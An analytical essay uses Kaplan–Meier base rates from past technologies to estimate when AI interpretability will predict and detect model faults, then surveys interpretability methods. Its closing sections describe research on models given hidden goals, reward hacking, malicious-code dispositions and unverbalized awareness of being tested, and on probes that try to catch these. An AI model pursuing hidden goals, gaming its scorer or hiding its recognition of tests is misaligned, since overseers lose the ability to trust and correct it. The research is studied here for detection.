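The first successful submarine telegraph cable crossed the English Channel in 1851. Telegraphers soon noticed that sharp signals came out of such cables late and blurred. In 1853 Michael Faraday traced the delay and blurring to the cable's capacitance, its ability to store electric charge. Only a layer of insulation separates the copper wire from the sea, so the wire has to fill with charge before a steady current can flow.

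William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) calculated the delay in 1854 with equations that Joseph Fourier had developed for heat. As Hunt (2004), in *Lord Cable*, explains, the delay is proportional to the cable's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance. If each mile has resistance r and capacitance c, then for a cable of L miles

delay ∝ rL × cL = rcL²

A cable ten times as long has ten times the resistance and ten times the capacitance, so the delay is 100 times as long. If the short cable can carry 100 letters a minute, the long one can carry only one.

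In 1855 Thomson compared the proposed Atlantic cable with a 300-mile line under the Black Sea that carried at most five words a minute. The Atlantic cable would be six times as long and have 36 times the delay, so it would carry at most about one word every seven minutes. Making the wire and its insulation six times as thick would restore the speed, because the resistance would fall to a thirty-sixth and the capacitance would stay the same. But each mile would then need 36 times as much copper and insulation.

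Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up telegraphy, called the law "a fiction of the schools". *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* gives his evidence. He measured a delay of 0.79 seconds through 498 miles of wire and 1.42 seconds through 1,020 miles, so doubling the length less than doubled the delay. He also connected three insulated wires side by side to imitate a thicker one, and found no improvement. Thomson answered that the result depended on the batteries and receivers at the two ends, and that three separate wires were not equivalent to one thick one. By his formula, the three wires should make no difference, because together they have a third of the resistance of a single wire but three times the capacitance.

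Thomson also admitted a mistake. He had applied the square law to the speed of the Black Sea line, which was slow mainly because of its instruments. He now calculated that the line could have carried nine letters a second, about 20 times the speed he had used. The square law still held, and dividing the new speed by 36 gives one letter every four seconds for the Atlantic, close to his revised figure of one every 3.5 seconds.

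His concession made the law easier to ignore. Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the project, had promised a working cable by the summer of 1857. The company had £350,000 to spend, while the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought the job needed about £2 million. A committee with no cable engineers recommended a thin conductor. Even Faraday told an engineering meeting, wrongly, that a thicker wire would increase the delay. Thomson, by then a director, knew this was wrong but believed that good instruments could make a thin cable profitable.

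The ships completed the cable on 5 August 1858, and it had stopped working by early September. Whitehouse's receivers could not read the signals from Newfoundland. The first words arrived on Thomson's mirror galvanometer, which showed faint currents by the movement of a reflected beam of light. Whitehouse had meanwhile sent pulses of probably more than 10,000 volts into a cable whose insulation was already faulty. The cable failed because of damaged insulation, so its failure is weak evidence for or against the square law, but it ruined the reputation of Whitehouse, the law's main opponent. *Redeeming Failure* (Hunt, 2020) adds that the promoters had a motive for blaming Whitehouse, because they wanted to present the failure as a series of correctable errors.

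An expensive cable through the Red Sea failed soon afterwards. According to PBS, a government inquiry concluded in 1861 that adequate research could have prevented such failures. The company promised to build its next cable to scientific specifications, and Thomson pressed for the standard electrical units needed to enforce them. A thicker cable snapped in mid-ocean in 1865. The following year the company laid another and repaired the broken one, and both worked.

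### Crystal detectors and the transistor

For semiconductors, the lag depends on which device counts as the first. In 1874 the German physicist Ferdinand Braun found that current flows more easily in one direction than the other between a metal point and certain crystals. From about 1906 radio operators used such contacts as detectors. A radio wave drives current back and forth too fast for headphones to reproduce, but a one-way contact removes half of each cycle, and the average of the remainder rises and falls with the speech or Morse code. Listeners prodded the crystal with a fine wire until they found a spot that worked, without knowing why some spots were better than others.

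Physicists needed quantum mechanics to explain it. In 1931 Alan Wilson described a semiconductor as a crystal with a small gap between the energies its electrons normally occupy and those at which they can carry a current. An early quantum theory of the contact, in 1932, predicted that current would flow more easily in the wrong direction. Walter Schottky and Nevill Mott, who later worked on cracks, corrected it in 1938–39. They showed that a barrier forms at the contact, and that a voltage lowers it in one direction and raises it in the other. In 1942 Hans Bethe, studying detectors for radar, derived the current through a thin barrier. For an ideal contact at room temperature it is

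I = I₀(e^(V/0.025) − 1)

where V is the voltage and I₀ is a constant for the contact. A tenth of a volt in the easy direction gives about 54 × I₀, and the same voltage reversed gives slightly less than I₀.

William Shockley's group at Bell Telephone Laboratories used this physics to look for a semiconductor amplifier. Shockley's first design did not work, and John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the crystal's surface were shielding the interior. While investigating the surface, Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor in December 1947. It amplified by a different mechanism from the one they had intended, so even this invention owed something to luck. By 1949 Shockley had published the theory of a better version, the junction transistor, and his colleagues then built it. Hearing aids with transistors went on sale around the end of 1952.

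The theory came in 1939, 65 years after Braun's discovery. Users of the radio detector had by then waited 33 years for an explanation of it. The transistor, a new product that the theory led to, came into regular use 13 years later, so its lag is minus 13 years.

### What made the quick cases quick

Wheeler and Thomson both worked from existing science, Wheeler from the rules of radioactive decay and Thomson from Fourier's equations. A few measurable quantities, such as two half-lives or a resistance and a capacitance, explained most of each problem. Each man also worked for the organisation that had the problem, although the cable company went against Thomson's theory when it chose its wire.

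These cases cannot show how fast a science catches up with a technology that people discovered by trial. Physicists built reactors because they understood fission, so the negative lag reflects only the order of events. Averaging minus 5 years for reactors with 72 years for aspirin gives 33.5 years, which describes neither case. The signal delay in cables is better evidence, because telegraphers encountered it unexpectedly and had an explanation within about two years. But they were lucky that an equation from another field fitted the problem, whereas users of crystal detectors had to wait for physicists to develop quantum mechanics.

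The table dates reactors from Hanford because the Chicago pile was an experiment. None of the four cases has a date for detection. In 1858, Thomson could tell from the shore that the fault in the Atlantic cable was 200 to 400 miles out, but the cable was already failing, and nobody had measured how often such tests missed a fault.

| Marker | Nuclear reactors, from 1944 | Signal delay in submarine cables, from 1851 | Crystal detectors, from 1906 | Transistors, from 1952 |
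|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 1942, Chicago pile (2 years before regular use) | 1853, Faraday's investigation (2 years) | 1874, Braun's experiments (32 years before) | 1947, Bardeen and Brattain's device (5 years before) |
| Explanation | 1939, theory of fission (5 years before) | 1853, capacitance (2 years) | 1938–39, Mott and Schottky's barrier (32–33 years) | 1949, Shockley's theory (3 years before) |
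| Prediction | 1942, Fermi's calculation of the pile's size (2 years before) | 1855–56, square law and corrected speeds (4–5 years) | 1942, Bethe's formula (36 years) | By 1951, working junction transistor (at least 1 year before) |
| Detection | Undated | Undated | Undated | Undated |
| Routine use | By 1974, Soviet rules on reactor control, which the RBMK broke (at most 30 years) | 1866, cables built to electrical specifications (15 years) | By 1945, purified silicon detectors for radar (at most 39 years) | 1952, Bell's training for other manufacturers (0 years) |

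## Calculating a base rate from the cases

The table lists the dates for boilers, wings, drugs and the other technologies. Where the evidence gives a range, the table uses the later year. Each lag starts at the technology's first regular use. A plus sign marks a censored case, a dash means the marker does not apply, and a question mark means no date is established.

| Technology | Start | Reproduction | Explanation | Prediction | Detection | Routine use | Lag to prediction | Lag to detection |
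|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | 1775 | 1851 | 1851 | — | 1860 or later | 139 | — |
| High-pressure boilers | 1800 | 1836 | 1849 | by 1915 | none by 1915 | 1852 | at most 115 | 115+ |
| Railway axles | 1830 | 1860 | 1950s | 1870 | ? | by 1870 | 40 | ? |
| General anaesthesia | 1846 | by 1899 | none yet | 1901 | ? | 1986 | 55 | ? |
| Submarine cables | 1851 | 1853 | 1853 | 1856 | ? | 1866 | 5 | ? |
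| Aspirin | 1899 | 1899 | 1971 | 1975 | ? | by 1999 | 76 | ? |
| Crystal detectors | 1906 | 1874 | 1939 | 1942 | ? | by 1945 | 36 | ? |
| Lift | 1909 | 1901 | 1918 | 1919 | — | late 1920s | 10 | — |
| Flutter | 1909 | 1928 | 1928 | 1935 | ? | by early 1950s | 26 | ? |
| Welded ships | 1941 | 1958 | 1946 | early 1950s | ? | none by 2002 | 10 | ? |
| High-speed flight | 1941 | 1950 | 1942 | 1952 | — | mid-1950s | 11 | — |
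| Nuclear reactors | 1944 | 1942 | 1939 | 1942 | ? | by 1974 | −2 | ? |
| Theory of programs | 1948 | 1948 | 1969 | 1969 | 1982 | by 1996 | 21 | 34 |
| Deployed software | 1948 | 1990 | ? | none yet | none yet | none yet | 78+ | 78+ |
| Lithium | 1949 | 1954 | none yet | none yet | ? | 1970 | 75+ | ? |
| Jet airliners | 1952 | 1954 | 1954 | late 1960s | 1978 | 1978 | 16 | 26 |
| Transistors | 1952 | 1947 | 1949 | by 1951 | ? | 1952 | −1 | ? |

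Detection matters most to someone who wants to find faults in an AI model, but only two technologies have a date for it. The main calculation uses prediction instead, because every technology has either a date or a minimum lag for that marker. AI would reach it once a rule could correctly predict, from a model's internal workings, how often the model will make some kind of error on new inputs.

The calculation excludes reactors and transistors, whose science came before their use, which leaves fifteen cases. AI can no longer follow that order because it is already in use without such a science.

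### Why an average of finished cases is too short

*Forecasting* suggests starting with the average of a few similar cases, but that average depends heavily on which cases the forecaster picks. The average time to prediction is 85 years for the steam engine, axles and aspirin, but about 10 years for welded ships, lift and high-speed flight. Using all fifteen cases leaves the forecaster less choice, but lithium and deployed software can't be included in the average because their lags haven't ended.

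The other thirteen cases have an average lag of 43 years and a median of 26. Both figures are too low because they leave out the unfinished cases, which tend to be the slow ones. Entering lithium as 75 years and software as 78 does not solve the problem, since their true lags are longer.

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 patients whose true median survival was 25 years. About a third were still alive when observation stopped. Discarding those patients gave a median of 22.1 years, whereas the standard method for censored data gave 25.1.

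### Working the Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

That method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Let S(t) be the chance that a technology still lacks the science t years after its first regular use. Then

S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where the symbol ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together, one for each lag up to t at which some technology reached the marker. In each term, dᵢ is the number of technologies that reached it at that lag, and nᵢ is the number "at risk", meaning those still waiting just before. As *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* explains, the number at risk falls both when a case finishes and when a case is censored. Lithium therefore counts among the technologies still waiting for 75 years and then leaves the calculation without counting as a success.

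| Years since first use | Technology reaching prediction | At risk, n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Submarine cables | 15 | 14/15 | 0.93 |
| 10 | Welded ships, lift | 14 | 12/14 | 0.80 |
| 11 | High-speed flight | 12 | 11/12 | 0.73 |
| 16 | Jet airliners | 11 | 10/11 | 0.67 |
| 21 | Theory of programs | 10 | 9/10 | 0.60 |
| 26 | Flutter | 9 | 8/9 | 0.53 |
| 36 | Crystal detectors | 8 | 7/8 | 0.47 |
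| 40 | Railway axles | 7 | 6/7 | 0.40 |
| 55 | General anaesthesia | 6 | 5/6 | 0.33 |
| 76 | Aspirin (after lithium leaves at 75) | 4 | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| 115 | Boilers (after software leaves at 78) | 2 | 1/2 | 0.13 |
| 139 | Steam engine | 1 | 0 | 0 |

S(t) first falls below one half at 36 years, so the median lag is 36 years instead of 26. The mean, the area under S(t), rises from 43 years to 53. The last few rows are unreliable. S(t) reaches zero only because the longest case in the list happens to be finished, and the boiler entry is an upper limit, since engineers may have had reliable rules well before ASME published its first code in 1915. Neither problem affects the early years, the ones that matter for AI.

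### The next five and ten years

AI has already waited for some time, so a forecaster needs the chance of success given that wait. If T years have passed, the chance that prediction arrives within N more is

1 − S(T + N)/S(T)

Leaving out reactors and transistors does not change the result of this formula. Including them would multiply S(t) by 15/17 at every point after first use, and that factor cancels.

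The start of AI's regular use can reasonably be dated in at least three ways. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to adopt the method. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a large language model. Mass use began with ChatGPT in late 2022. As of December 2026, AI has been in regular use for 14, 6 or 4 years, depending on the starting date.

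| Clock starts | Years elapsed, T | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 1 − 0.67/0.73 = 9% | 1 − 0.60/0.73 = 18% |
| 2020 | 6 | 1 − 0.73/0.93 = 21% | 1 − 0.67/0.93 = 29% |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 − 0.93/1 = 7% | 1 − 0.73/1 = 27% |

The difference between 7 and 21 per cent in the five-year column is mostly an accident of timing. Three technologies reached prediction in their tenth or eleventh year. The 2020 clock covers years 6 to 11 and includes all three, while the 2022 clock stops at year 9 and excludes them. With a six-year horizon, the 2022 clock would give 20 per cent.

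Pooling years 4 to 24, the span the three clocks cover between them, gives a steadier figure. In those years the fifteen technologies had a combined 229 years without prediction, and six of them reached it. The rate is therefore 6/229, or 2.6 per cent a year. If that rate is constant, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−0.026 × 5), or about 12 per cent, within five years and about 23 per cent within ten.

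All these figures have wide margins of error. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* warns that Greenwood's method, a common way to calculate the margin for a Kaplan–Meier estimate, makes it too narrow, and recommends Wilson's method for small proportions. For the 2022 clock, one of the fifteen technologies succeeded within five years, which gives a range of 1 to 30 per cent by Wilson's method. Four succeeded within ten years, which gives a range of 11 to 52 per cent. More cases would narrow the range at any one date, but the whole curve would still be uncertain. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports a simulation with 200 cases per run, in which the usual 95 per cent limits contained the entire true curve in only 38.8 per cent of runs.

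### What four cases can show about detection

The calculation for detection has four usable cases. Detection took 26 years for jet airliners and 34 for the theory of programs, while the times for boilers and deployed software are censored. No detection was observed before year 26, and the oldest AI clock will reach only year 24 by 2036, so the estimated chance of detection is zero for every clock at both horizons.

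A zero based on four cases is weak evidence. The calculation used for drug trials with no bad results, solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, gives p = 0.53, so the four cases are compatible with any chance from zero to 53 per cent. Dating detection in airliners from the 1974 specification instead of the 1978 rule would alone raise the ten-year chance on the 2012 clock from zero to 25 per cent.

Most of the question marks in the table are there because nobody is known to have measured how often inspectors or doctors miss a fault. Leaving those technologies out probably makes detection look quicker than it was. In the two cases with both dates, detection came 10 and 13 years after prediction. A forecaster can therefore treat the figures for prediction as a rough upper limit for detection, although a useful instrument can sometimes arrive before the theory.

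### Checking the result with Davidson's prior

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses a different method, which needs no table of lags, to forecast when a computer program will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. It treats each year of research as a trial that either succeeds or fails, with the same unknown chance of success every year. The forecaster starts with φ, an estimate of the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimated yearly chance as failures accumulate.

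One way to do this is to imagine some trials that took place before the real ones. Suppose there was one imaginary success and 1/φ − 1 imaginary failures, so that successes made up a fraction φ of the total. Write a for 1/φ − 1. After n real failures, there are a + n failures among a + n + 1 trials, and the chance that the next year also fails is (a + n)/(a + n + 1). The chance that m more years all fail is

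(a + n)/(a + n + 1) × (a + n + 1)/(a + n + 2) × … × (a + n + m − 1)/(a + n + m)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (a + n)/(a + n + m). The chance of success within m more years is therefore

m/(1/φ − 1 + n + m)

With φ = 1/50, four years of failure and a five-year horizon, this is 5/(49 + 4 + 5) = 5/58, or about 9 per cent. With φ = 1/20, it is 5/(19 + 4 + 5) = 5/28, or about 18 per cent.

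| First-year chance, φ | 5 years, n = 4 | 10 years, n = 4 | 5 years, n = 14 | 10 years, n = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 1/50 | 9% | 16% | 7% | 14% |
| 1/37 | 11% | 20% | 9% | 17% |
| 1/20 | 18% | 30% | 13% | 23% |

The choice of φ matters much more than the choice of clock. At φ = 1/50, the formula starts with 49 imaginary failures, so ten more real failures change the estimate little. Raising φ to 1/20 removes 30 of the imaginary failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, also stresses how heavily the method depends on this one number, which comes from a subjective choice of comparisons.

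Davidson had good reasons for keeping φ low. The oldest rule of this type, from the mathematician Laplace, sets φ at 1/2. By that rule, researchers starting work on AI in 1956 should have expected a 91 per cent chance of matching human intelligence within ten years. Davidson preferred values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice, and thought anything above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. He based the 1/50 limit on an optimistic reading of 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects, which took a median of 75 years. He noted that the list was biased towards successes.

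Those limits were for building a machine that can do nearly everything, which may well be harder than developing a diagnostic science. Under this formula, the median wait is 1/φ − 1 years, so the historical median of 36 years implies φ = 1/37. A value of 1/20 implies a median of 19 years, but only five of the fifteen technologies reached prediction that quickly. Using 1/20 is defensible only with a specific reason to expect AI to reach prediction faster than most of the technologies in the table.

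The prior agrees well with the Kaplan–Meier result, but the agreement at φ = 1/37 is not independent evidence, because that value comes from the same cases. The method also leaves out any sign of how close researchers are to succeeding, and counts every year as an equal trial. Davidson relaxed the second assumption by defining trials in other ways. His central estimate for human-level AI by 2036 was 4 per cent when each trial was a calendar year, 8 per cent when it was a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers had done, and 15 per cent when it was an increase in computing power. The last two estimates are higher because more of these trials occur each year when a field is growing rapidly.

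### Cases that nobody remembers

The list probably has too few quick cases, because people are less likely to write about a machine whose faults engineers understood within a few years. Alligon and colleagues describe the medical version of this problem, called left truncation. Patients who die before they can join a registry never appear in it, so the disease looks less deadly than it is. In one of their simulations, 42 per cent of patients were missing for this reason.

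Forgotten cases affect the results for AI less than it first appears. Those with lags of less than four years would not change the results, because AI's lag is already longer than that. Cases with somewhat longer lags would change them. For example, five forgotten technologies with lags of ten years each would raise the pooled ten-year chance from 23 to 35 per cent.

Some slow cases are probably missing as well. If people abandoned a technology before anyone explained it, few historians would record how long it had gone unexplained. Statisticians call such abandonment a competing risk, and treating it as ordinary censoring is a mistake because the awaited event can no longer happen. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of transplant patients in which this mistake raised the estimated five-year chance of relapse from 32 to 52 per cent. AI developers could likewise replace today's kind of model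 before anyone has learned to predict its errors.

### Related cases and hindsight

The Kaplan–Meier formula multiplies probabilities, which assumes that the events are independent, as *Survival Analysis Part I* notes. Several of the events in these cases were related. Theodorsen built his flutter theory on the theory of lift, and the investigators of the Comet could draw on earlier work on axles and glass. The Second World War sped up research on ships, fast aircraft and radar detectors at the same time. The fifteen cases therefore contain less information than they would if they were independent.

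Aviation has the most influence on the base rate. Lift, high-speed flight and jet airliners are three of the six successes between years 4 and 24. Without those three cases and flutter, the pooled chance of success falls to about 8 per cent in five years and 15 per cent in ten.

Hindsight affects the choice of end points. Prandtl's wing theory counts as prediction from 1919 because engineers later confirmed it, but a British specialist asked in 1920 might have said that the problem was still unsolved. Someone assessing AI in 2026 faces the same difficulty, because researchers may already have published the result that historians will later choose as the end point. If so, comparing AI with finished cases makes it look further behind than it is.

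One test of this problem is to end each lag at explanation instead of prediction. Many individual lags change greatly: the lag for axles rises from 40 years to 120, high-speed flight falls from 11 to 1, and anaesthesia goes from 55 to unfinished. But the pooled chances barely change, to 11 per cent in five years and 20 per cent in ten. Changing the starting point also has little effect. Measuring the lags for the steam engine, lift, flutter, high-speed flight and crystal detectors from the first working device or first sign of trouble gives 10 and 18 per cent.

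### Which class does AI belong to?

A deeper objection, which careful dating of the cases can't answer, is that any event belongs to many classes and its probability can change with the class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and usually regard it as a defect of theories that define probability as a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. Davidson's prior therefore doesn't avoid the problem, since the forecaster needs a class to choose φ.

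The same problem arises with the table. If a neural network resembles a drug, because people found both by trial and error, the relevant lags are 55, 76 and more than 75 years, and the chance of prediction within ten years is zero on all three clocks. If it resembles a wing, because experimenters can test it easily and change one feature at a time, the lags are 10, 11 and 26 years, and the chance is 67 per cent on the 2022 clock. Mathematical conjectures are a third class. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal applied the Kaplan–Meier method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and fitted a curve on which half remain unsolved after 117 years. On that curve, the chance that a conjecture is solved is about 3 per cent in five years and 6 per cent in ten. Bergal lists some biases, including that people are likely to remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved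 it.

That last base rate has also become outdated, because a base rate for research holds only as long as people do the research in much the same way. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of a geometrical conjecture that had been open since 1946, after AI had helped to solve others.

More data would not settle which reference class is right for AI, because AI is an individual case. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

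This leaves room for people to choose a class that suits their conclusion. *The Outside View isn't magic* uses the name "reference class tennis" for disputes over whether an example belongs in the class. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* puts self-improving AI in a class with only two other members, the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and concludes that people should not expect things to continue much as before. Even a forecaster who takes one case from each of six fields (steam, metals, flight, drugs, software and electrical devices) can choose cases to suit a conclusion. On the 2022 clock, choosing the quickest case from each field gives a 50 per cent chance of prediction within ten years, and choosing the slowest gives zero.

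Using several classes and reporting how much their base rates differ is a partial remedy. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that choosing a class already requires some idea of what counts as similar, which is the judgement that base rates were supposed to replace. The variety in the mixed class of fifteen is an advantage because it means AI is not an obvious outsider. AI is probably no more different from a telegraph cable than a telegraph cable is from lithium. But a class that can include almost anything provides little information about any one member.

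### A rough range

The table compares the pooled estimate with the variations. The last two rows use Davidson's formula with four years elapsed.

| Calculation | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen cases | 12% | 23% |
| Any one case removed | 10–13% | 20–25% |
| All four aircraft cases removed | 8% | 15% |
| Earlier starting dates | 10% | 18% |
| Explanation instead of prediction | 11% | 20% |
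| Prior with φ = 1/50 | 9% | 16% |
| Prior with φ = 1/20 | 18% | 30% |

The chance of prediction within ten years is below 50 per cent in every row, but far from negligible. This holds when any one case is removed or the starting rule is changed, but not when the class is deliberately narrow; the figure for aerodynamics is 67 per cent. The separate results for the three AI clocks depend much more on single cases. Removing submarine cables lowers the five-year chance on the 2022 clock from 7 per cent to zero, and removing jet airliners does the same to the 2012 clock.

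Judging from the record, prediction has perhaps a 5 to 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and a 15 to 30 per cent chance by the end of 2036. The estimates vary within these ranges depending on the method and starting date. With so few cases, chance variation could raise the 2036 figure to around 50 per cent. Detection is probably less likely by either date, but four cases are too few to estimate how much less.

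## How far AI interpretability has come

The base rate does not reflect what interpretability researchers have already achieved. Large language models can be scored on the same five markers as boilers and wings. The detection marker needs the closest look. A method meets it only if it can find hidden faults in a working model and has a known miss rate.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Researchers first tried to read networks one neuron at a time. They ran many images through a network and looked at which ones made a given neuron respond most strongly. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, some neurons responded to a single thing, but one famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls that in 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which a signal for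 cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons.

The usual explanation was superposition. A network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the pattern, adds the results and sets a negative total to zero. If only A is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). The total is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network reads all three correctly. If A and B occur together, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read as only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that seldom occur together, but it makes a single neuron hard to interpret because one neuron can take part in several concepts, as the first neuron here does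 in all three.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping patterns. It converts the neuron values x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of f). The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt values, the second penalises using many entries of f at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call these entries features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

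In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used features to trace circuits. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, which gave a graph leading from the prompt to the answer. They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for Texas and answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento.

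The same approach can explain a model's faults. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), framing multiple-choice questions in harmful-sounding language cut a model's accuracy from 100 to 48.1 per cent, and adjusting a single feature restored most of the lost accuracy. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, but an explanation that lets researchers repair a fault is much stronger than a plausible label for a feature.

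### Probes, lenses and descriptions in words

A linear probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder. To build one, a researcher averages a model's internal values over prompts that have some property, then subtracts their average over prompts that lack it. The result is a direction, d. For a new prompt with internal values h, the score is d · h, which is high when the prompt resembles the first group. Researchers can also steer the model by adding d to its internal values, or subtracting d from them, while it runs.

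A probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to find. The Jacobian lens does not. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change to h in a middle layer alters the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J, which leaves the general tendency and removes most of what is peculiar to one prompt. The lens is then

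lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the numbers, U is the table the model itself uses to give every word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that h inclines the model to use, now or later. When a model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token (a word or part of a word), and its output from roughly the first third of a model is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to a few positions in the text that corrupt the average, and got more reliable readings by discarding them. More fundamentally, much of a model's work doesn't depend on the representations that the lens reads. Anthropic reports that a model still produces fluent text and recalls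 simple facts when researchers suppress those representations.

Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal values in whole sentences. One copy of the model writes the description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the values from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained both copies to make the rebuilt values accurate. They note that this training does not directly reward true descriptions, so they checked important findings by other methods.

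### Searching for a planted fault

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and tested whether four teams who did not know the goal could discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a digest of research papers.

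This result supports giving auditors more access but is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. In a follow-up, people who already knew the answer compared eight techniques and found that data analysis and sparse autoencoders worked best. Some black-box methods also showed promise, such as getting the model to play a character not inclined to keep the secret. According to the digest, synthetic training documents probably made the goal easier to trace than an accidental flaw would be.

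Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used an automated benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on two models with known flaws. The lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" for one trained to please the biased program that scored its answers.

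### Comparisons with simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler tools on practical tasks in tests by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this expectation was largely wrong, and that results were also poor for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The team had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders rebuild neuron values more accurately, but later concluded that it did not know what a given improvement in accuracy was worth. It still considers autoencoders good for finding things nobody thought to look for.

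Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect an internal signal when a model cheats on a task, using little enough computation to run in real time. Such probes are trained on cheating that people have already recognised, and how often they miss other kinds is unknown.

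### A label for every answer

Developers usually measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each conversation whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. Yet unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent with Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to show that a drop in such remarks can be misleading.

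Internal probes might detect when a model suspects a test without saying so, but checking a probe requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model took it for a test. Asking the model later does not establish what it thought the first time. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to an answer whenever it thinks it is in a test, using 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that do this. Further training removed most talk of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5 per cent of answers. It appeared in 94 per cent when the instructions described the conversation as an evaluation.

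The researchers then tried 10 linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's output, and activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about internal values. Each method had to predict which answers would carry the sign before it appeared. The score was the chance that a method ranked a random answer with the sign above a random answer without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. No method consistently beat guessing, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues.

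The researchers fitted every method to the original model, so that it could not simply learn what the sign meant, and then applied it to the retrained model. This made the test harsh in one respect, because the retrained model may represent tests differently. The sign is also an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but the original model remarked on being in a test in 14 per cent of its HarmBench answers, nearly three times the sign's rate there. The sign probably misses some cases in which the model recognised a safety test. Even so, this is the best available evidence on detection, because misses can be counted answer by answer.

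| Test | Compared with | Could misses be counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, 2025 | A team without weights or training data | No, there was one model with one hidden goal |
| Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | Ordinary linear probes | Yes, on labelled text |
| Natural language autoencoders, 2026 | AI agents with other tools | Only for planted faults |
| Jacobian lens on flawed models, 2026 | The models' known flaws | Only for two planted faults |
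| Single neurons, 2026 | Keyword search and trained classifiers | Yes, on labelled harmful text |
| Probes, lens and oracles, 2026 | Guessing | Yes, with an imperfect label |

### Why the true faults are unknown

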